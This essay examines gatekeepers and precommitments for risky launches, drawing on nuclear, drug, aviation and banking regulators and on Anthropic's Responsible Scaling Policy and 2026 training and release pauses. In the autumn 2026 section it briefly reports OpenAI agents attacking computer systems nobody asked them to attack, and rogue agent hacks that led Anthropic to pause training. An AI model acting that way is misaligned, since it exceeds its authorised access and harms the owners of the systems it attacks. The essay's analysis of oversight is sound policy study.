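NASA has a separate team check any software whose failure could endanger astronauts. NASA's *IV&V Overview*, which takes its definition from the engineering society IEEE, divides this team's independence into technical, managerial and financial. (IV&V stands for independent verification and validation, or checking that the developers built the product right and that they built the right product.)

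Checkers are technically independent if they use their own expertise instead of accepting the developer's analysis. They are managerially independent if they decide what to examine and can report a problem without the developer's permission, and financially independent if the developer doesn't control their budget. A team with its own managers and money will still repeat the developer's mistakes if it runs the developer's model. A team of excellent engineers may lose its funding after an awkward finding if the developer controls the budget. The National Academies note that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut this kind of checking when they should expand it.

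Rosenbacke and colleagues reduce the matter to "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". Their example is the energy company Enron, which paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen millions to audit its books. Andersen approved them, and both firms collapsed.

A checker can pass all three tests and still have no power except to complain.

### A ladder with weak rungs

Bank supervisors begin with a question, then send a warning, then give an order. If they need to go further, they can freeze a product, block a dividend or make the bank raise capital, and their most severe power is to withdraw its licence. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want something similar for AI companies, say that supervisors use the milder powers a thousand times for every time they withdraw a licence. The milder powers work as long as the bank believes that the next step will follow.

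Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two big banks, apparently stopped believing it. Between 2018 and 2022, its supervisor, the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), carried out 108 on-site reviews and listed 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high or critical risks (FINMA, 2023). From 2012 it also issued nine reprimands and completed eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank. FINMA concluded that it had exhausted its legal powers.

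The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) only partly agreed. It blamed Credit Suisse's own leaders for the crisis, but regretted that FINMA never withdrew its recognition that the bank guaranteed proper business conduct, a condition of holding a Swiss banking licence. Its report, *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), adds that FINMA had to repeat some requests for years and very rarely turned them into formal rulings. Over the eleven years to 2022, the bank lost CHF 32.3 billion and paid CHF 31.7 billion in bonuses and other variable pay.

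FINMA also weakened one of its own triggers for intervention. In 2017 it granted the parent company relief from a coming accounting change, expecting the effect to be about CHF 8 billion, but it turned out to be CHF 15.3 billion. Without the relief, the parent's capital ratio would have been 5% by late 2022, well below the legal minimum, and FINMA would have had to demand new capital at a time when the bank might have found it easier to raise. Customers withdrew more than CHF 100 billion that October, and UBS took the bank over in an emergency deal in March 2023.

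Taking away a global bank's licence could cause the collapse that supervision is supposed to prevent, so the threat is hard to believe. Suppose a regulator orders a bank to fix a fault, which would cost CHF 100 million. If the bank thinks ignoring the order carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a licence worth CHF 30 billion, its expected loss is only CHF 30 million, and it does nothing. If it instead expects a 50% chance of a CHF 300 million fine, its expected loss is CHF 150 million, so it fixes the fault.

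FINMA could not impose fines. FINMA (2024) complained that foreign supervisors could impose them and intervene earlier. In August 2026 the government proposed giving FINMA both powers, along with penalties that grow while a bank is late in carrying out an order (Swiss Federal Council, *Too-big-to-fail regulations*, 2026). Swissinfo's *Swiss Bankers Face Mandatory Bonus Deferral Under Reform* reports that the changes will take effect in 2029 at the earliest, almost six years after the bank failed.

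### The agency that did both jobs

In 1954 the US Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging private nuclear power and protecting the public from it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000) describes how this dual role worked in its first big test.

In January 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers had much less experience with this type than with ordinary reactors. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The AEC kept the report internal. That June, before the AEC had decided whether to let the companies build, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that they would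 break ground on 8 August and that he would attend the ceremony.

The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed what the experts had concluded. The governor of Michigan asked for a copy of the report and the AEC refused. On 2 August the AEC granted a conditional permit by three votes to one, with Murray voting against. Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, said, "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do." He thought the safety questions would probably be answered in time, and that waiting for the answers might delay a very important programme.

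The companies still needed a second licence before they could run the reactor, so the permit exposed nobody to radiation. But a gatekeeper will find it harder to refuse a finished plant after letting the developer spend years and a fortune building it. The reactor did start up, and in October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. One accident ten years after the vote doesn't prove that the vote was wrong, but Vance's own account of the vote comes close to proving it.

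Nothing suggests that the majority stood to make money. In Walker's account, they feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union, and they were more confident that someone would solve the safety problems than that anyone would build the reactors. Congress had made promotion part of their job, which was enough to sway their judgment.

Congress considered creating separate agencies after the dispute. Its staff advised against this, mainly because good people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. Instead, a 1957 law made the expert committee permanent, required it to publish its reports on licences and made public hearings compulsory. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because the same law gave reactor owners the accident insurance it wanted for them. The reforms were useful and easy to carry out, but they didn't change the commissioners' goals.

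By the early 1970s the AEC was in disputes over emergency cooling, radiation limits and a nuclear waste site in Kansas that it had announced without a thorough geological survey. A new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry in 1971 that the agency would act as a referee, but the public still distrusted it. Critics compared its dual role as promoter and regulator to a fox guarding a henhouse. President Nixon also wanted a separate licensing agency, but to approve plants faster after the Arab oil embargo. According to *Our History*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed on splitting the AEC. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the law that split it to 11 October 1974. The NRC took over regulation the following January, and a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy took over development.

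### The charge that the NRC delays too much

Between 1978 and 2012 the NRC approved no new reactor construction. Utilities stopped applying because demand for electricity had slowed, costs had risen, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had frightened investors, so the gap that critics often cite is weaker evidence against the agency than it seems. The effort each application requires is better evidence. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says its first took more than $500 million and two million hours of work. If fossil fuels supply the power that a delayed reactor would have produced, people also breathe the smoke, and an agency that counts only radiation overlooks that harm.

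The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to rewrite its mission so that licensing is efficient and, as Utility Dive quotes the law, "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits. The NRC now describes its work as "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of the technology. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to balance safety against economic and security benefits and to meet fixed deadlines, including 18 months for an application to build and run a reactor, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025).

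Rules followed quickly. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports a 553-page proposal in July. *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes an October rule on hearings about objections to a licence. These hearings often took years, but under the rule most should finish within about a year. They will also start before the NRC's staff finish their technical review, which saves months but may require objectors to argue before they have seen the staff's conclusions.

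In November the NRC narrowed the work of the expert committee that the AEC overruled in 1956. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) says the committee will concentrate on significant safety issues, including reactors that are "truly novel or noteworthy", which would presumably have included the Lake Erie breeder. Another new rule lets companies applying for a commercial licence rely more directly on the Department of Energy's past authorisation of a demonstration reactor of the same design. The NRC calls this an additional way to demonstrate a design's safety functions, and it still makes the final decision. But the Department of Energy inherited the AEC's job of developing nuclear power, so some of the promoter's judgement is again entering the gatekeeper's review.

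Telling a gatekeeper to weigh benefits is reasonable, because mistaken delays also do harm, but telling it to get reactors built is a different instruction. A gatekeeper judged by how many reactors it licenses is in much the same position as the AEC because, unlike one told to weigh benefits, it cannot count turning down a bad reactor as a success. The reforms contain some of both instructions, and the NRC has not yet worked under them long enough to show which will matter more.

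### Two months in the autumn of 2020

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether Americans can buy a medicine, faced the same pressure over a much shorter period. In the autumn of 2020 it had to decide how long companies must monitor volunteers in Covid vaccine trials before it would authorise a vaccine. The FDA wanted a median of two months after the last dose, meaning that at least half of the volunteers had been monitored for that long. Most serious reactions to vaccines appear within about six weeks. Protection can also be strongest soon after an injection, so a very short trial may overstate how well the vaccine works.

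The two-month rule made it almost impossible to authorise a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November. The White House held up the FDA's guidance, and President Trump said it sounded political. On 6 October the FDA published its criteria anyway, in briefing papers for its outside advisers, and the White House cleared the guidance the same day. Trump complained on Twitter of a "political hit job".

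Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked, and applied for authorisation on 20 November, once it had the two months of data. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December, the day after its advisers met in public. Newspapers reported that the White House chief of staff had told the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to authorise it that day or resign. Hahn disputed this account.

The rule's clearest harm was the eleven-day delay between Pfizer's announcement and its application. Pfizer had also dropped an earlier look at its results after talking to the FDA, so the announcement might have come sooner. The health economist Sumedha Gupta and colleagues estimated that vaccination had prevented up to 140,000 American deaths by 9 May 2021, or about 960 a day from the first injections. If the whole campaign had run eleven days earlier, it might have saved roughly another 10,000 people.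 On the same basis, removing the full 32 days between announcement and authorisation might have saved about 30,000. Both figures are probably too high, because factories were still making the doses that most people received in the spring, and an earlier authorisation would not have sped up production.

The extra weeks revealed no serious new danger. The vaccine's best-known serious side effect, an inflammation of the heart that mostly affects young men, was too rare for the trial to detect. If none of 22,000 vaccinated people has a reaction, it could still affect one person in 7,000. Watching the same people for longer would reveal only additional reactions that appear late. In hindsight, the medical benefit of the extra weeks was small, though nobody could have known that in October.

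The wait may have done more for public trust. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who would get a Covid vaccine fell from 72% in May to 51% in September, while politicians were arguing about the timing, and recovered to 60% in late November. One percentage point is about 2.6 million adults. If vaccination saved one in 500 of them, a one-point rise would prevent about 5,000 deaths, and a two-point rise would offset even the higher estimate of deaths from the eleven-day wait. Nobody knows whether the rule made people more willing to be vaccinated, since Pfizer's excellent results arrived before the November survey and must explain much of the recovery.

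The two-month rule looks defensible, but not obviously right. The three weeks of review that followed are harder to justify, because thousands of people were dying every day. Britain had authorised the same vaccine on 2 December.

Trump could have dismissed Hahn at any time, but he could not easily have found a company willing to launch without the FDA's authorization. In September the heads of nine vaccine developers had publicly promised not to apply for it until a large trial showed that their vaccine was safe and effective. The developers needed people to trust the product, and for once they wanted a strict gatekeeper more than the government did.

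### Nobody sees the victims of delay

The most serious objection to gatekeepers is that they take the blame for wrong launches but almost never for wrong delays. When the FDA approves a bad drug, newspapers can interview the victims, but people who die while it holds up a good one don't know that the drug could have saved them. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), from the free-market think tank FEE, says these people lie in an "invisible graveyard". The Mercatus Center similarly argues that fear of blame has shifted the FDA from promoting health to merely protecting it.

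This effect could be strong. Suppose that a wrong launch and a wrong delay do equal harm, so a fair gatekeeper should approve anything more likely than not to be safe. If the public notices 90% of wrong launches but only 10% of wrong delays, an official who wants to avoid blame will approve a launch only when he is at least 90% confident that it is safe. Even an official who isn't afraid of blame may become too cautious, because if he hears about only one kind of mistake, he may come to think it is the only kind he makes.

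Patients and companies push for approval, however, and sometimes win. In November 2020 none of the FDA's eleven advisers voted to accept the main trial of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm as primary evidence that it worked. The FDA approved it the following June, and three of the advisers resigned. Gatekeepers' incentives are lopsided, but whether they favor approval or refusal probably depends on who is pressing hardest at the time.

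### Is the FDA too strict?

One way to find out is to calculate how strict the FDA should be. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) does this for 25 of the deadliest diseases in America. Drug trials usually use a threshold of 2.5%, so an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. A higher threshold approves more ineffective drugs but rejects fewer effective ones. The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is, which varies with the disease.

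*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) sets the harm of taking a useless drug with side effects at 0.07 per patient, on a scale where death is 1. The harm of missing a good drug is the severity of the disease, calculated from deaths and disability, which ranges from 0.04 for chronic kidney disease to 0.71 for pancreatic cancer. The paper assumes that half of all drugs tested work. It also counts the harm of the trial itself, since a larger trial makes everyone else wait longer.

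For a trial of a given size, the best pass mark on the trial's test score follows from their assumptions:

λ = μ/2 + ln(c₁/c₂)/μ

Here μ is the average score of a drug that works (a useless one averages zero), c₁ is the harm of approving a useless drug, and c₂ is the harm of rejecting a good one. When the two harms are equal, the pass mark is halfway between the two averages. A deadlier disease raises c₂, which lowers the pass mark. The table shows some of the results.

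| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

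The published version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which tell the same story.

By this standard, the FDA's usual threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five. But those five, which include diabetes and chronic lung disease, account for about three-quarters of the cases in the study. People who cite the study to show that the FDA is killing patients by delay tend to mention pancreatic cancer, which affects about 23,000 Americans in the data, rather than diabetes, which affects nearly 24 million.

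With the threshold for pancreatic cancer and a trial of the recommended size, about 22% of the drugs approved for the disease would be useless, compared with 3% under the usual threshold. But the FDA would approve 99% of the good drugs instead of 81%. Many dying patients would probably accept that tradeoff.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs work. If only one in five did, the best threshold for a trial of the same size would be about 14%. The calculation also assumes that every drug has the same side effects, and it ignores that companies might test their drugs less carefully if approval were easier. The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials, which a useless drug would pass only about once in 1,600 attempts, though the agency makes exceptions for serious diseases. Still, the method makes a gatekeeper state how it weighs the two mistakes, which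 an official with a vague duty to be careful never has to do, and anyone can then dispute the numbers. Like Rogoff's central banker, a gatekeeper should be cautious only up to a point, and this method is one way to find that point.

### The 737 MAX

A gatekeeper can also fail by letting the developer do the gatekeeper's job. Boeing designed the 737 MAX to fly so much like earlier 737s that their pilots would need no new simulator training. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, but key officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify every airliner, did not fully understand the change.

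American law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's own employees to check an aircraft on its behalf. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they perceived undue pressure. These employees failed all three of NASA's tests because they shared the designers' assumptions, reported to Boeing's managers and were paid by Boeing.

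In October 2018 a faulty reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and 189 people died. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes during the life of the fleet. It issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The following March a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and many others had already done so.

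Economists call a regulator "captured" when it comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. Capture describes part of what happened here, but the FAA also lacked the staff to do all the work itself. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that this would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The FAA had delegated checks for decades, while flying became very safe. Boeing also admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and a company can deceive a fully independent gatekeeper too.

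Delegation was most dangerous when Boeing made a change that nobody outside the company had properly examined. A sensible rule would let the manufacturer check familiar parts but send anything new, or changed late, back to the gatekeeper. A law passed in December 2020 moved some way towards this. It also requires the FAA to approve individually the employees authorised to do the checks, and forbids their managers to interfere with them.

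### Who pays the gatekeeper

Company fees cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on regulating human medicines. Nuclear companies fund most of the NRC's budget, and the firms that FINMA supervises fund all of FINMA's. All three gatekeepers appear to fail the financial test.

It matters, though, whether the company paying the gatekeeper can also choose it. A drug company pays the FDA more than $4 million to apply, whether or not the drug is approved, and it cannot switch to a more lenient regulator. Enron could have hired another auditor. Swiss banks still choose and pay the audit firms that check them, and the Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee found weaknesses in how the authorities oversaw those firms.

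The industry's influence over the FDA comes mainly from the terms of the fees, which the agency negotiates with companies before Congress renews them every five years. In return, the FDA promises to act on most ordinary applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed their data. If the finding is right, a deadline can weaken a gatekeeper even when nobody overrules it.

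### The designs compared

| Gatekeeper | Who appoints its leaders | Who pays | Who can dismiss them | What happens when a deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1956 | President and Senate | Taxpayers | President, for misconduct or neglect | No fixed deadline |
| NRC, 2026 | President and Senate | Mostly the companies it licenses | President, who removed a commissioner in 2025 | It can charge less in fees, but the company still has no licence |
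| FDA | President and Senate | Taxpayers and drug companies | President, at any time | It misses a target, but the drug stays off the market |
| FINMA | Swiss government | The firms it supervises | Swiss government | If a bank is late, it can repeat the order or escalate, but not impose a fine |
| Boeing's authorised staff, before 2020 | Boeing, under the FAA's supervision | Boeing | Boeing | The aircraft is late and their employer loses money |

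A deadline that pressures the gatekeeper to answer is much safer than one that treats its silence as approval. The FDA uses both kinds. A company can begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it submits its plans, unless the FDA objects, but it can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it, even if the FDA misses its deadline. That division seems sensible, because a first trial exposes a few dozen volunteers, while selling the drug exposes the general public.

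The columns on who appoints and who can dismiss show a weakness that the three tests of independence miss. Apart from Boeing's staff, every gatekeeper in the table is reasonably separate from the developers, but all of them depend on politicians, who may be advocates themselves. In 2020 the president, not Pfizer, pressed hardest for an early vaccine. In Switzerland, FINMA's chair resigned at the end of 2020, after political pressure on the agency had grown and relations with the finance minister had soured. The government chose the successor at the minister's request. Fixed terms and dismissal only for stated reasons would help protect a gatekeeper from political pressure, but would also make it harder to remove one that delays too much.

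## Rules fixed in advance, and the pressure to change them

A developer that needs nobody's approval can still limit itself through precommitment, which means adopting a rule in advance to bind a later decision. The developer keeps the power to launch but sets the conditions before it has seen the safety results or has a finished product to sell. People seem to weigh evidence more fairly if they form a view before they have a side, so an early rule is probably less biased than a late judgement. But a developer that writes its own rule can usually change it later.

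### What makes a rule bind

A binding rule needs a measurable trigger, like the written crosswind limit that kept *Challenger* on the ground the day before its last launch. A promise to launch "when it is safe" has no such trigger, so the decision still depends entirely on the judgement the promise was meant to restrain.

Someone other than the developer also has to check whether the conditions for a launch hold. The rule itself has to be hard to change, or changing it has to require an outsider's consent. The launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters met neither requirement, because the manager in charge of the boosters could waive it.

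Checking matters as much as punishment. Suppose a company would earn $500 million by breaking its rule and launching three months early, but would lose $2 billion in fines and lost business if anyone found out. If outsiders discover one breach in five, the expected loss is $400 million, so the company can expect to profit from breaking the rule. If they discover half, the expected loss rises to $1 billion, which is more than the company would gain.

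A rule that nobody could change would also be a mistake, because the people who write it cannot foresee every emergency. If changes require an outsider's consent, the developer can still correct a bad rule but will find it harder to drop a good one that has become inconvenient.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known precommitment in AI is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy's principle as "conditional, or if-then, commitments". If tests showed that a model had a dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause training or withhold the model. The first version required tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power,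 and at least every three months.

The policy therefore had a trigger, though Anthropic left the safeguards for much more capable models largely undefined. It was weaker on the other conditions, because Anthropic ran the tests, judged the results and could amend the policy.

Even so, the policy changed what Anthropic did. The company says the policy led to increasingly accurate filters to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It first activated the stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's.

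The early revisions were small, but several of them loosened the rule. In a log of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) discloses two minor lapses in the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and it left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Its remedy for the late test, in the October 2024 version, was to extend the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic said this would avoid rushed work, and that one lesson of the year was that its policies needed more flexibility.

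In May 2025, the month ASL-3 came into use, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic called the change minor. Perhaps it was, but the company narrowed a requirement just as it came due, which is when a precommitment is most useful.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, rewrote the policy completely and removed the promise to pause alone. Anthropic gave three reasons.

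It was no longer clear whether the trigger had been met. Claude models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. It had applied the stricter safeguards anyway in these doubtful cases, and so had accepted the burden of proof. But it could not persuade other companies and governments to act on ambiguous evidence.

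The company also said that politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and that it might be impossible for any single company to meet the requirements for the most capable models. It quoted a report in which the research organisation RAND called its own highest security standard for AI models "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

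The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces a list of safety goals. "Rather than being hard commitments, these are public goals," the company wrote, and it promised to grade its own progress. Every three to six months, it publishes a report on the risks of its models, and outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. An appendix keeps a narrower promise to delay development and launches as needed until Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. That promise applies only while Anthropic is ahead of its rivals.

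Three more versions came out by the end of May. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which adds no obligation because every company has that freedom. Version 3.2 was more useful. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

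### An admitted change or a silent breach

Announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise, because employees, customers and legislators learned they could no longer count on a pause and had a chance to respond. Anthropic also made the change before its models had clearly reached the higher levels, and published its reasons. A company that formally kept the promise but interpreted every doubtful test in its own favor would have misled people for longer.

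But openness does not help people who had already relied on the promise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Anyone who turned down another job because of the promise to pause gave up that job for a commitment the company later withdrew. Some people had relied on less than a firm public commitment. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly got the impression from Amodei that Anthropic had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch.

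Amodei also argues that good practices spread because rivals copy them to compete for staff, which he calls a "race to the top". If OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied the promise, they can also follow a rival in backing away from it.

A promise to pause is valuable mainly when pausing would hurt the company that made it, and Anthropic removed its promise when that began to look likely. The best defence of version 3.0 is that pausing alone until the company reached an impossible standard would have meant leaving the field, which Anthropic never intended. If so, the 2023 policy should have stated an exception for that case from the start.

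### "If we wait, someone worse will launch first"

The exception for a lost lead depends on the following argument, which people have made about many technologies.

1. If we wait, a rival will launch before us.
2. The rival is less careful, so its launch would be more dangerous than ours.
3. If we launch first, the rival will not launch, or its launch will do less harm.
4. Our haste will not make the rival faster or more reckless.
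5. So waiting adds risk.

People usually state only the first two premises. In the discussion under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader defends Anthropic using rough numbers, arguing that stopping alone is a bad bet if a quick launch has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic does it and only 60% when anyone else does.

Suppose those figures are right, and that a year's wait would cut Anthropic's own risk from 20% to 10%. Let q be the chance that the rival launches first during that year. The risk from waiting, in per cent, is then

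40q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 30q

This is below 20% if q is less than a third. So even if the rival is twice as dangerous, the company should wait unless the rival has at least a one-in-three chance of overtaking it. If the rival is no more dangerous than Anthropic, waiting is better whenever q is below 1.

The calculation also assumes that the first launch prevents the second. This might be true of superintelligence, if the first system could stop anyone from building another, but with ordinary AI models, rivals can release theirs a few weeks later. If both companies launch regardless, and either launch could cause a disaster, the total risk is 52% when Anthropic launches now and 46% when it waits.

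The argument is therefore sound when a rival is close behind, demonstrably more dangerous and unwilling to wait, and when launching first would stop it. Evidence for this would include the rival's timetable, its accident record, and its response to a request that it pause too. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind them. On those figures, competition with China is no reason for American companies to refuse a joint delay of six weeks. At most, the argument limits how long a developer can wait.

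The fourth premise is also doubtful. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws others into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices. He considers even the best of those practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks the second race doesn't make up for the first.

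Rivalry can also be a reason to pause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgements Gan used. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a slowdown. Development would resume, as slowly as possible, only if China seemed determined to race, so the plan would test the first premise instead of assuming it.

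### Why the argument is so persuasive

Someone who already wants to launch can use the competition argument to see haste as a duty. The argument also depends on facts that rivals keep secret, and motivated reasoning has the most effect where the evidence is mixed. The more careful she thinks she is, the less evidence about rivals she needs to justify launching. Suppose she put the risk from her company's launch at 1% today and 0.5% after a year's wait, and the risk from a rival's launch at 40%. She would then refuse to wait if she gave the rival more than about a 1.3% chance of launching first.

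Work on a technology can also continue after the original reason for it has gone. Fear of a German atomic bomb was a main reason for starting the Manhattan Project. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work went on. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was one of very few people who left.

An advocate of launching before a rival can test her argument by asking whether the rival's staff could make it word for word. If they could, it does not show which of them should go first. A better response to a real rival is a conditional rule, under which each developer pauses if the others do and someone checks that they have. Such a rule removes the fear of losing ground only to the extent that the checking is reliable.

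### The delays of autumn 2026

Amodei called for something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

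He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He wrote that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Bostrom argues for pausing late for the same reason.

By then Anthropic had stopped some training for several weeks, after two incidents it reported in July. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) calls Anthropic the second of the leading companies to disclose such a pause. This is some evidence against the claim that rivals never stop.

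Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, announced two further delays, which news reports often confused. Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It wanted to make the model harder to steal and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not good enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had also limited its own staff's use of one model. Only the pause in releases directly postpones a launch, since training exposes few outsiders unless something goes wrong.

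A six-week training delay may hardly change when dangerous AI arrives, even though six weeks is a long time between close competitors. Lifland's group estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, mainly because research continues in the meantime, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei had written that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Gan estimates that a month's pause, taken early, lowers the risk by about three percentage points. At that rate, two or three days would lower it by about a quarter of a point.

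That leaves out how the company uses the six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Their work could matter more than the delay. She also reports that the company's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. If investors did not mind this delay, Anthropic's willingness to accept it is weak evidence that the company would accept one they did mind.

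A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether anyone could tell a real pause from a normal gap between training rounds. The public cannot, though outside evaluators might be able to. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given employee-like access to METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and to SecureBio and Accenture.

Anthropic also adopted a new rule as an experiment. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. If the company kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, Lifland's group expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. A short wait that applies to every model can therefore achieve more than a single long one. Amodei wants the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days, which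 the group thinks would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

Amodei makes one larger promise. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This may be sincere, but only a change in his company's beliefs would trigger it, and those beliefs are what a conflict of interest is most likely to distort.

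### Limits on capability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed their own limits on the day Amodei published his second essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He will be right if the developer that wants to pass a limit also decides whether its safeguards are sufficient.

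OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a way to measure the limits. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives each of n words the probability p when it sees the words before it, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p over the n words)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of Pachocki's decision to publish OpenAI's figures even though they help competitors. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. At the new rate, developers would take one year to reach a limit that had looked seven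 years away.

A numerical trigger is better than a vague standard only if the number tracks the danger. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's curve, but pointed out that perplexity measures only pretraining. Models then go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for success at practice tasks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability, against 149 for OpenAI's o3, but it predicted text better, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped it first.

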